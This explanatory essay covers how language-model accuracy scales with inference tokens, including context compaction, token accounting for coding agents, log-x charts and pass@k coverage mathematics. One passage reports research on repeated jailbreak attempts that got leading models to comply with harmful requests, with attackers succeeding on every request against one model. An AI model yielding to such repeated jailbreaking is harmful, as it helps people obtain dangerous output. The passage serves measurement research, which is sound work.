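# Scaling inference by orders of magnitude: what a steady gain per tenfold increase in generated tokens would add up to

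## Generated tokens and what budgets from 100 to 10 million mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it once, which takes a great deal of computation. Answering each question then takes a much smaller amount, which researchers call inference compute or test-time compute. For years, developers improved answers mainly through more training. Since about 2024, they have also done so by letting the model write more before it finishes. On many tests, accuracy rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the amount of writing grows tenfold. The total gain this pattern would produce between a hundred units of text and ten million depends first on what one counts.

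### Tokens and written-out steps

The budgets are counted in tokens, pieces of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. To generate text, the model takes in the user's question plus whatever it has already written and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 100 tokens takes 100 runs, which must happen one after another.

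Each run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work it can do between one token and the next. A model that must answer 347 × 86 immediately has to do nearly the whole multiplication in one run. If it first writes that 347 × 80 is 27,760 and that 347 × 6 is 2,082, later runs can use both results from the text, and only an addition remains. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner compared this to the difference between blurting out the first thing that comes to mind and working on a scratchpad.

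Researchers call this written working a chain of thought. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, developers start with an ordinary model trained on a huge volume of human text, then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts difficult problems and receives feedback on its solutions. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that this training taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and switch approach when the current one was failing. These habits all use tokens, which is part of why a reasoning model can make some use of a larger token budget (the most tokens it may use on one task).

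A trajectory is one continuous run of a model on a task, including its reasoning, its use of tools and the answers it submits. Extra tokens can lengthen one trajectory, which is serial scaling, or go into several separate attempts, which is parallel scaling. Parallel scaling requires a way to choose among the results. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts. It reached 93% with 1,000 attempts ranked by a separately trained scoring function. The selection method can matter a good deal. When OpenAI entered a related model in a programming olympiad with 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points with a selection strategy and would have averaged 156 with submissions picked at random.

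### Getting past the context window

A single trajectory cannot continue indefinitely, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models, and the smallest context window among them held 200,000 tokens. Ten million generated tokens would fill that window fifty times.

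Context compaction lets a model work past this limit. As the text nears the limit, the model summarizes the earlier part, the software replaces that part with the summary, and work continues in the freed space. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens. The coding model in OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) repeats it until the task is done, over millions of tokens and, in some internal tests, for more than 24 hours. OpenAI described the model as its first trained to work across several context windows this way.

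Summaries lose details. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* points developers to a custom summarization prompt for cases where the standard summary drops something that a later turn needs. A trajectory of ten million generated tokens, compacted every 130,000, would go through more than 75 summaries. A detail from the first 130,000 tokens would survive only if every summary kept it or the model had saved it to a file.

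### Generated tokens and total tokens

Most very long trajectories come from agents, which are models that use tools in a loop. At each turn the model writes something, typically a command. The software runs the command, appends the output to the text and calls the model again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models that fixed real software faults this way. In that setup, every call included the full, unchanged history of earlier calls, so the same text was counted again and again.

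Rereading the history adds up quickly. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 generated by the model and 1,500 returned by a tool. Each call reads the whole history so far, so the first reads none, the second reads 2,000 tokens, and the hundredth reads 198,000. Over all 100 calls, the model reads 9.9 million tokens and generates 50,000. A count that includes both comes to about 10 million tokens, of which the model generated about 0.5%.

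Real logs look similar. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models generated 3.6 million of the 992.5 million tokens, or 0.365%. Another 94.8% came from rereading text that the provider had already processed and cached, about 260 tokens for every one generated. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of coding agents repairing bugs, cached rereading made up 96% of all input. Bai and colleagues found that agentic coding used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning problem and 1,200 times as many as a multi-round chat about code, mostly because of input.

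The 0.365% figure is probably low for benchmark runs, because the engineer kept long sessions open and each new task began with the history of earlier ones, whereas a benchmark usually starts every task afresh. A model that answers an exam question without tools reads the question once, so nearly all the tokens counted are generated text. McFadyen and colleagues, whose budgets cover input, output and reasoning together, describe the usual 64,000-token limit on one exam sometimes as output tokens and sometimes as total tokens. The difference hardly matters for a single answer without tools, but for a coding agent, confusing the two could put a result's token count off by a factor of 270, which is more than two tenfold steps.

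Counting total tokens instead of generated tokens can also change the apparent gain from each tenfold step. As long as the history keeps growing, the amount of text read grows with the square of the number of calls. In the invented example, doubling the calls to 200 would double the text generated and quadruple the text read. A tenfold increase in generated tokens then means nearly a hundredfold increase in total tokens, so a gain of ten points per tenfold increase in generated tokens is only about five points per tenfold increase in total tokens. Compaction weakens this effect by keeping the history short, after which the two counts grow more or less together. It doesn't cap the total, though. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of context compression, distinguishes peak context, the largest prompt in any one call, from consumption summed over all calls, and a compaction threshold limits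 only the peak.

### Six budgets

The table below covers budgets from 100 to 10 million tokens and gives the time one trajectory would take if the model generated every token itself at 100 tokens a second. That speed is realistic, since runs in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) that used up an allowance of 8,192 tokens took a median of about 79 seconds, or slightly over 100 tokens a second. An earlier series ran at about 181 tokens a second.

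McFadyen and colleagues collected or set most of the example limits. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many fields, and FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that models attempt using code.

| Tokens | Time at 100 a second | Typical use | What the example counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 second | A short answer without written working | Generated |
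| 1,000 | 10 seconds | A step-by-step solution to a school mathematics problem | Generated |
| 10,000 | 1 min 40 s | One question of Humanity's Last Exam under its original limit of 8,192 | Generated |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | The same exam with a long chain of thought (Moonshot AI allowed its Kimi K2 Thinking model 96,000 in 2025) | Generated |
| 1 million | 2 h 47 min | One FrontierMath problem under the limit common since late 2025 | Total |
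| 10 million | 27 h 47 min | One FrontierMath problem or long command-line task under McFadyen and colleagues' expanded limit | Total |

The token counts for the uses in the last two rows are totals, but the times are for generated tokens alone, so they are far too long for those uses. At the ratio in the engineer's log, ten million total tokens include about 36,500 generated ones, which take six minutes to write, plus time for reading and using tools. The 28 hours apply to a model that writes ten million tokens in one go. GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max's runs of more than 24 hours show only that runs can last that long, not that a model wrote that many tokens, since an agent spends part of its time waiting for programs to finish.

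A total of ten million input and output tokens per task is now fairly ordinary. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents lay out analog circuits for chips, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 11.2 million tokens per task and a score of 0.75. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 used 34.5 million and scored 0.48, so you can tell little about the quality of the work from the token count alone.

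### Aschenbrenner's conversion into human time

In the same June 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner converted such budgets into working time to illustrate what they might mean. He treated a token as a word of inner monologue and assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. The right-hand column below converts the smallest number in each row into time at that speed.

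| Tokens | Aschenbrenner's equivalent | Smallest number at 100 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 1 minute |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 minutes |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 1 h 40 min |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 16 h 40 min |
| Millions | Multiple months | 167 hours, about four workweeks |

Ten million tokens, one step beyond the table's first million, would come to 1,667 hours, or about 42 working weeks.

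This was a conjecture about models that did not yet exist. By Aschenbrenner's account, the models of mid-2024 could reason coherently for only hundreds of tokens before they went off course or got stuck. Long context windows helped them read long texts but hardly helped them write any. He argued that a person can do far more in months than in minutes, and that a model able to keep going might too, even if the quality of each token did not improve. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and to correct its errors, which is close to how OpenAI described o1's training three months later. The table only converts token counts into working time, and gives no reason to think that a model's work around its millionth token would be worth as much as a person's work in the fourth week.

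Evaluators often express what a model can do as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares human task times with the tokens that agents needed on cybersecurity and software tasks. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions.

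Aschenbrenner assumes that an hour of thought is only 6,000 tokens, so the two scales look very far apart. Much of the gap may come from counting reread tokens. AISI's budget charts count total tokens. If these figures do too, then at the engineer's ratio of generated to total tokens, two million total tokens would contain about 7,300 generated ones, close to Aschenbrenner's figure for an hour. The match is much worse for a 40-hour week. Aschenbrenner's assumption gives 240,000 tokens, while a billion total tokens would contain 3.65 million generated ones, about fifteen times as many. These comparisons are rough because they apply one person's coding log to other people's tasks, and AISI reports a wide spread around its trend.

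### The o1 chart

Aschenbrenner's table was not based on accuracy data. The first widely seen data of that kind came in two scatter plots in OpenAI's announcement of o1 on 12 September 2024. Both showed the share of AIME problems that o1 solved with a single answer, one against the compute used for its reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used at test time. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute covered the same distance, and in both plots accuracy rose in a nearly straight line.

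In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord traced later graphs of this kind back to this one and proposed calling them log-x charts. He warned that they make results look better than they are, because a straight line on a log-x chart means that each further gain multiplies the compute required, rather than adding the same amount each time as it would on an ordinary chart.

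OpenAI had also left the numbers off the horizontal axes. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord worked out that each axis covered almost exactly a hundredfold range, and a later OpenAI version with relative numbers confirmed this. Over that range of test-time compute, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80%, or about 30 points per tenfold step. Relative numbers still don't show where the range starts, so the dots could have run from 300 tokens to 30,000, or from 1,000 to 100,000. Either way, o1's line covered two of the five tenfold steps between 100 tokens and ten million.

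## What a constant gain per tenfold increase adds up to

o1's line could not have continued across all five steps. At 30 points per tenfold step, it would add 150 points to a score that cannot go above 100%. A gain that lasts from 100 tokens to ten million has to average 20 points per step or less. The total also depends on what stays constant from one step to the next. People who call a gain steady usually mean a constant number of percentage points, but the constant could also be the factor by which the odds of success grow, or the share of errors that each step removes.

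### A constant number of points

If each tenfold step adds the same number of points, then

accuracy = a + g × log₁₀(T / T₀)

Here T is the token budget, T₀ the starting budget, a the accuracy at T₀ in percent, and g the gain per tenfold increase in percentage points. The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases from T₀ to T, so it is 1 at ten times the starting budget, 2 at a hundred times, and 0.301 at double.

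The gain per tenfold increase, g, is the rise in accuracy between two measurements divided by the number of tenfold steps between them. McFadyen and colleagues took the rise in score over the last doubling before their largest budget and divided it by 0.301, because a doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold step. They counted anything under one point per tenfold increase as weak remaining growth.

Suppose a model scores 20% with 100 tokens and gains 10 points with each tenfold step. Ten million tokens is five steps away, so the model would score 20 + 50 = 70%. The line reaches 100% after eight steps, at ten billion tokens, and beyond that the formula gives scores above 100%. It falls to 0% at a single token. A line that gains g points per step can therefore hold for at most 100/g steps, which is ten steps in this example and about three and a third at o1's rate.

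The gain from each extra token falls quickly. The slope of the line at budget T is about 0.43 × g / T points per token, so a token added at ten million adds a hundred-thousandth as much as one added at 100. The first step takes 900 extra tokens to gain ten points, or 90 tokens per point, while the fifth takes nine million for the same gain, or 900,000 per point. That last step uses 90% of all the tokens, and a user who stopped at one million would still get 60%.

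Within each tenfold increase, each percentage point also takes more tokens than the one before, since every point multiplies the token budget by 1.26. Going from 20% to 21% takes 26 more tokens, while going from 69% to 70% takes about 2.1 million more.

When the gain per tenfold increase in tokens is constant, each equal addition of tokens helps less than the one before. At ten points per tenfold increase, for example, going from 500 to 1,000 tokens adds 3 points, while going from 8,000 to 8,500 adds about a quarter of a point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on AIME problems, raising the budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens in increments of 500. The benefit of each increment shrank as the budget grew and turned negative beyond 12,000 tokens. A constant gain per tenfold increase is compatible with the shrinking benefit but not with the decline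 beyond 12,000 tokens.

### Constant growth in the odds

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, and a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. Odds can grow without limit while the chance stays below 100%.

Suppose each tenfold step triples the odds. A model that starts at 1 to 99 reaches 3 to 99 after one step and 243 to 99 after five, which is a 71% chance of success. The LessWrong post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* models individual tasks this way, with the chance of success following a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve) as the logarithm of compute increases. If x is the number of tenfold steps, the curve is

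p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βx))

The odds are then e^(α + βx), and each step multiplies them by e^β. For tripling, β is about 1.1.

The gain in percentage points now depends on the model's current success rate, p. The curve rises at a rate of β × p × (1 − p) per tenfold increase in tokens. If each tenfold increase triples the odds of success, that rate is about 27 points at a success rate of 50%, 18 points at 20% or 80%, and only 1 point at 1%. The middle of the curve therefore looks nearly straight and both ends look flat.

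Evaluators sometimes report gains on this scale in logits, the natural logarithms of odds. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, built a benchmark of 820 problems and estimated each model's ability in logits at several thinking settings. Six models gained between 0.62 and 0.92 logits from the low setting to the high one. On a problem where one logit of ability adds one logit to the score, these gains multiply the odds by about 1.9 to 2.5. A gain of 0.62 logits would raise a score from 50% to 65%, or from 95% to 97%, so logits compare weak and strong models more fairly than percentage points do.

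Gains can run out on this scale too. GPT 5.4 Pro gained 0.012 logits between its high and extra-high settings, well within the margin of error. The settings don't correspond to fixed multiples of tokens, so these results can't be used to calculate a gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

### A constant cut in errors

The third possibility is that each tenfold step removes the same share of the remaining errors. If the model starts with 80% of its answers wrong and each step removes 30% of the errors, the error rate falls to 56%, then 39%, 27%, 19% and finally 13%. This is a power law, with the error rate proportional to the token budget raised to a power of about −0.155. Halving the errors takes 88 times as many tokens.

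Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), also by Toby Ord, discusses a much slower power law from language model training. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling results, halving the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, took a million times as much training compute, so each tenfold increase cut the loss by about 11%. Loss isn't the same as the share of wrong answers, but if that share fell at the same rate, it would go from 80% to 45% after five tenfold increases.

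Under a power law, accuracy stays below 100% however large the budget grows. But the power law fails for budgets that are too small. In the example, the error rate would be 114% one step below the starting point.

Some errors may also persist however much compute is added. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, fitted 650 measurements with a formula containing a separate error term for each of two resources, plus a floor that neither resource could lower. The formula accounted for about 90% of the variation, and an alternative that multiplied the two resources' effects had a 53% higher squared error. When the terms are separate, adding more of one resource reduces only its own part of the error. If 10 of the 80 points of error in the example belonged to such a floor, and only the other 70 fell by 30% per step, the model would get 22% of answers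 wrong at ten million tokens, rather than 13%.

The table puts the three examples side by side.

| Token budget | Ten points per step | Odds triple per step | Errors fall 30% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 3% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 8% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 21% | 73% |
| 1 million | 60% | 45% | 81% |
| 10 million | 70% | 71% | 87% |

With tripling odds, 50 of the 70 points come in the last two steps. Someone who tested that model only up to 10,000 tokens would see a rise of 7 points and might well conclude that extra tokens hardly help. With a constant cut in errors, 41 of the 67 points come in the first two steps, and the same person would probably expect too much from the later ones.

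### Why a short line does not settle the extrapolation

The three patterns are harder to tell apart in real data than in the examples above, which have different starting points and rates. Suppose a model scores 20% with 100 tokens and 50% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase could have added 15 points, doubled the odds of a correct answer, or cut errors by 21%, since all three patterns fit both scores.

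| Token budget | Constant points | Constant growth in odds | Constant cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 33% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 65% | 67% | 60% |
| 1 million | 80% | 80% | 69% |
| 10 million | 95% | 89% | 75% |

An extra measurement at 1,000 tokens would barely help tell the two predictions apart. They differ there by less than 4 points, while a score from 100 questions, each answered once, has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Running the same questions several times at every budget reduces the noise. McFadyen and colleagues ran five trajectories per task, but their FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so each problem counted for more than 8 points. The predictions differ much more at ten million tokens, where the model would fail on 5% of questions if each tenfold increase in tokens added a constant number of points,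 and on 25% if each cut errors by a constant proportion.

The same ambiguity applies to o1's chart. A straight line from 20% to 80% over two steps and a curve on which the odds quadruple at each step both pass through 50% in the middle, and they are never more than 2 points apart between those ends. One step later, the straight line would be at 110% and the odds curve at 94%. A constant cut in errors fits less well because it would put the middle at 60%.

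Measuring over a wide range of budgets helps most in telling the patterns apart, especially if the range includes budgets at which a model scores close to 0% or 100%. Many measurements within a narrow range help much less. The 32 budgets in *When More Thinking Hurts*, for example, span only one and a half tenfold increases.

### Ord's argument about log-x charts

Even a line that did continue would be expensive to follow. The formula for constant points can be turned around to give the tokens needed for a chosen accuracy:

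T = T₀ × 10^((accuracy − a) / g)

Because accuracy is in the exponent, the number of tokens needed grows exponentially with the accuracy wanted. In the log-x essay for Forethought, Ord called this a bad sign because computer scientists often take exponential growth in the resources required to mean that a problem, or at least the current approach to it, is intractable. Such growth is also typical of brute force, where a program tries the most basic approach again and again.

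Ord compared o1 with a repeated-sampling experiment that ran models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best solution. Those results also looked fairly straight on a log-x chart between about 20% and 80%, and bent into an S-curve over a wider range. A straight line therefore can't show whether a model is reasoning well or just getting more chances.

Ord guessed that o1 was better than brute force, since otherwise OpenAI would probably not have needed so long to develop it. Its exponential scaling is consistent with that guess, because refined methods can also need exponentially more compute. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord restated the broader worry that the steady gains come from exponentially rising inputs, and no input can rise exponentially forever. Ord allowed that new methods might take over as old ones run out, so a long upward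 trend could consist of many stacked S-curves.

This argument is convincing about cost, but less so about whether extra tokens are worth generating at a given moment, because a hundredfold increase from 100 tokens is only 10,000 tokens. Those take about a minute and a half to generate at the speed assumed earlier.

### What would count as progress

A new model's high score doesn't show that the model is better if the score could have come from spending more on inference. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are simple for people and hard for language models, while o1 had reached 32%. Nobody had tested the two at the same inference cost, according to the essay for Forethought. Even o3's low setting used more than ten times as much compute as o1's low setting, and its high setting used more than a thousand times as much. OpenAI had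 also fine-tuned o3 for the benchmark.

Ord proposed comparing models' whole curves of score against cost and looking for three kinds of change. The least impressive is a shift to the left, where the new model reaches every score at the same fraction of the old cost. If a model gains 10 points per tenfold increase in spending, making it three times cheaper adds about 5 points at every budget.

A steeper slope reduces the number of tokens needed to reach a given score. Ord gives an example from game-playing programs that search through possible moves and replies. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the decision, which halves the exponent in the amount of computation needed and so doubles the slope on a log-x chart. For the model that starts at 20% with 100 tokens, doubling the gain from 10 to 20 points per tenfold increase would cut the tokens needed to reach 70% from ten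 million to about 32,000.

A higher ceiling can matter even more, because it makes higher scores possible. If the old system levels off at 40% and the new one at 80%, the old system could not have reached 60% on any budget. Ord also wanted developers to plot brute force and human performance on the same chart. When METR compared people and models on machine-learning research tasks in 2024, people's scores rose more steeply with extra time than those of the models then available.

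McFadyen and colleagues later measured three quantities close to these tests for successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI: the budget at which a model first passed 5% success, the average gain per tenfold increase in budget after that point, and the score at the largest budget. They then calculated how well each quantity tracked release date, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On the five main benchmarks they compared six models, or 15 pairs.

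The score at the largest budget improved most consistently from older to newer models. On FrontierMath and on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the newer model scored higher in 14 of the 15 pairs (a correlation of 0.87). On Humanity's Last Exam it did so in 13. Newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets on every benchmark, but less reliably, in 10 or 11 of the 15 pairs. The newer model had the steeper slope in 12 pairs each on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but the slope showed almost no trend on Humanity's Last Exam or on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. On a set of 71 cybersecurity challenges with ten models, the slope and the final score each had a 0.94 correlation with release date.

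These results are good evidence that newer models do more with large budgets, but weaker evidence that their slope is steeper in Ord's sense, because measuring in percentage points exaggerates slopes near the middle of an S-curve. Suppose two models both triple their odds of success with each tenfold increase in tokens, and the newer one needs a tenth of the tokens to reach the same score. At a budget where the older model scores 45%, the newer one scores 71%. The average gain per tenfold increase since passing 5% is then 16 points for the older model and 19 for the newer one, even though the curve has only moved left. Ord raised the same problem when comparing versions of o1. Measuring the slope in logits would remove this effect. Many of the curves were also still rising at the largest budget, so the scores there may not be ceilings.

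### What a percentage point is worth

Ord measures benefit in points of accuracy, but the value of a point varies. An increase from 50% to 51% prevents one failure in 50, while an increase from 98% to 99% prevents half of all failures. If a person has to check every answer until the model is almost always right, the early points save little work and the last few may save nearly all of it. This difference between early and late points matters even more when a task needs many correct steps in a row.

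Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving systems at Tesla, calls this climb the march of nines. According to O'Reilly, going from 90% to 99% takes about as much engineering effort as getting to 90% did, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much again. VentureBeat argues that the difference between software that usually works and software people can depend on determines whether companies adopt it.

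Each extra nine divides the errors by ten, so if each nine takes the same engineering work, each unit of work removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. Adding nines by generating more tokens could be far harder. If each tenfold increase in tokens removes 30% of errors, one nine takes six and a half increases, or about 2.9 million times as many tokens. If each increase triples the odds of success, going from 90% to 99% takes about 150 times as many. If each increase adds ten percentage points, in a straight line, reaching 99% takes only eight times as many tokens, and reaching 99.9% takes just 23% more. That is a good reason not to trust a straight line near the top of a test, where the most valuable points may be.

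Ord accepts part of this reply, granting in *The Scaling Paradox* that real-world effects may grow much faster with compute than scores on technical measures do. In the discussion with Tremlett and Ord, Ben West considered OpenAI's suggestion that the value of better models rises exponentially along with their cost. West noted that if a task is worth the human wages it replaces, a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, which can't cover a cost that more than doubles. He found that way of pricing too simple and asked for evidence on how value changes with capability. Ord doubted that OpenAI's matching graphs of compute and revenue were such evidence, because growing revenue may be paying for the compute.

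The value of extra inference could also jump at a threshold. The LessWrong post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* accepts that logarithmic returns probably limit the widespread use of expensive inference, but makes an exception for cases where a single $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. Those prices are three tenfold steps apart, which would add 30 points to an exam score at ten points per step, but could be enough to produce a proof of an open problem.

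## Why accuracy can rise in a straight line against the logarithm of tokens

The straight line comes from averaging over many problems of different difficulty. A single open problem can't gain ten points with each tenfold increase in tokens, because a model either solves it or doesn't. A larger budget raises the chance of solving it, but that chance doesn't follow a straight line either. The effect of averaging is easiest to work out for a model that spends its extra tokens on separate attempts.

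### One problem, many attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Coverage, also called pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems in a test. A problem counts as solved even if no one can tell which attempt is correct. If all attempts are about equally long, ten times as many attempts means ten times as many generated tokens, so k can stand in for tokens on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis.

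With p = 0.001, the chance of success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and practically 100% after 10,000. It passes 10% at 105 attempts and 90% at about 2,300, so most of the climb happens within 1.3 tenfold steps. The curve is nearly flat before and after. Changing p shifts this S-curve left or right with little change in its shape. With p = 0.00001, for example, the climb from 10% to 90% runs from about 10,500 to 230,000 attempts.

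### Many problems of different difficulty

Suppose a test's problems are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from p = 1 to p = 0.00001, so that a fifth of them have p between 1 and 0.1, a fifth between 0.1 and 0.01, and so on. After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all the problems with p well above 1/k and hardly any with p well below it. Each tenfold increase in attempts lowers that boundary by a factor of ten, so the model solves another fifth of the problems.

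Averaging the coverage formula over this spread gives roughly (ln k + 0.58) / 11.5 for k between 10 and 10,000, which is a straight line when k is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

| Attempts | One problem with p = 0.001 | Problems spread from p = 1 to p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10 | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 10% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 98% |

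Coverage climbs by about 20 points per step in the middle of the range and by somewhat less at the ends. If the same number of problems were spread over ten powers of ten instead of five, the gain would be about 10 points per step. A gain of 30 points per step, which was o1's rate, would need a spread of only about three and a third powers of ten.

A logarithmic spread arises easily. If the model gets each choice in a solution right a tenth of the time, p is 0.1 for problems that depend on one choice, 0.01 for two and 0.001 for three. A test with equal numbers of each kind would look much like the example.

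### Coverage up to 10,000 attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early measurement. Ord compared its repeated-sampling experiment with o1 in the log-x essay for Forethought. The experiment used five benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder competition problems), MiniF2F-MATH (theorems to prove in the proof-checking language Lean), CodeContests (competitive programming) and SWE-bench Lite (real software bugs). The models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem on the first four benchmarks, and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a full multi-step run with tools.

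Coverage rose smoothly on all five. On SWE-bench Lite, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, an average of 17 points per tenfold increase in attempts. The best system limited to a single attempt scored 43% at the time. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, or about 8 points per tenfold increase, since few unsolved problems were left. The tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH over four tenfold increases.

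Even after 10,000 attempts, Gemma-2B reached only 7.1% on CodeContests, and every Pythia model stayed at zero. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training had included too little code.

They fitted most of the curves with the formula c ≈ exp(−a × k^−b), where c is coverage and a and b are positive constants for each model and test. When coverage is near 100%, this formula is almost the same as the constant cut in errors described earlier. The fit was noticeably poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. Models from the same family had S-curves of nearly the same shape, shifted left or right.

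### Where the shape of the curve comes from

The fitted formula is puzzling because, on any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails should fall exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and repeated attempts to jailbreak leading models, meaning to get them to comply with harmful requests that they normally refuse. The chance of failure did fall exponentially on each problem or request, but the average over all of them usually fell as a power law.

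The difference comes from the hardest problems. Easy problems drop out of the average quickly, so after many attempts nearly all the remaining failures are on problems with a tiny p. How fast the average falls then depends on how many such problems there are. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, failures follow a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

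This gives a concrete meaning to the three patterns from the previous section:

- A constant gain in points means that each tenfold range of difficulty contains equally many problems.
- Constant growth in the odds means that most problems are of middling difficulty, with fewer at both extremes.
- A constant cut in errors means that each harder range contains a fixed fraction of the number in the range before. If errors fall by 30% per step, each range has 30% fewer problems than the last.

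Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception in the jailbreaking data. The attackers succeeded on every request within their budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average, and their success rate rose faster than any power law. Something similar must happen at the end of any test whose problems are evenly spread in difficulty, because once the number of attempts is well above 1/p for the hardest problem, the failure rate falls exponentially.

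### Whether the attempts are independent

The coverage formula multiplies the chances of failure together, which is valid only if the attempts are independent. That seems doubtful when one model answers the same prompt repeatedly. *UpSkill* (2026) warns that such attempts can be strongly correlated, especially when the software nearly always picks the most likely next token, and discusses replacing k with a smaller effective number of attempts. If the software always picks the most likely token, every attempt is identical and extra attempts add nothing.

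Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the correlation under more ordinary settings. They analysed a log in which a small Llama model attempted each of 500 MATH problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If something about a session affected all its attempts together, the success rate on a given problem would have varied between sessions by more than chance. The variation hardly exceeded chance, and the estimated correlation was 0.0007. This is only one small model at one setting, but the result is unsurprising, because the software makes fresh random choices for each attempt.

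The correlation between attempts looks large only when one pools attempts at different problems. Bay and Yearick put it at 0.4 to 0.6 in the GSM8K and MATH data from Brown and colleagues. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because the problem is easy or hard for that model. The coverage formula already accounts for this if each problem has its own p.

Using the average p for every problem badly overestimates coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 27% of its attempts right on MATH. If that had been its chance on every problem, coverage would have reached 96% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 100. The measured figure after 100 was 82.9%. The objection therefore holds against predictions based on an average success rate, but not against the explanation of the straight line, which depends on the differences between problems.

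The formula also covers problems where a misconception spoils every attempt. These have p = 0, so no number of attempts will solve them, and coverage can never exceed the share of problems with p above zero. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 problems in the CodeContests data. Some of these may have a p of one in 100,000 rather than zero. Others may have faulty tests. Of the 122 CodeContests problems with Python solutions, Brown and colleagues found 35 whose automatic checks rejected at least one solution listed as correct. On GSM8K, the only problem that the 70B model never solved had a wrong answer in the answer key.

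Attempts become dependent when the model can see its earlier failures. *Seq@K* (2026) compared five independent attempts with five in which the model received feedback along the way, across 26 model-benchmark pairs. The final success rates of the two methods were moderately correlated (0.68), mostly because both started from the same first attempt, but the gains from the second to the fifth attempt had a correlation of −0.08. A model's gain from repeated sampling is therefore a poor guide to its gain from a longer trajectory in which it can correct itself.

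### Minimum lengths for serial work

A similar argument works for a single long chain of thought. Suppose each task needs some minimum number of tokens, and the model solves it if the budget is at least that large. Then

accuracy at T tokens = share of tasks whose minimum is T or less

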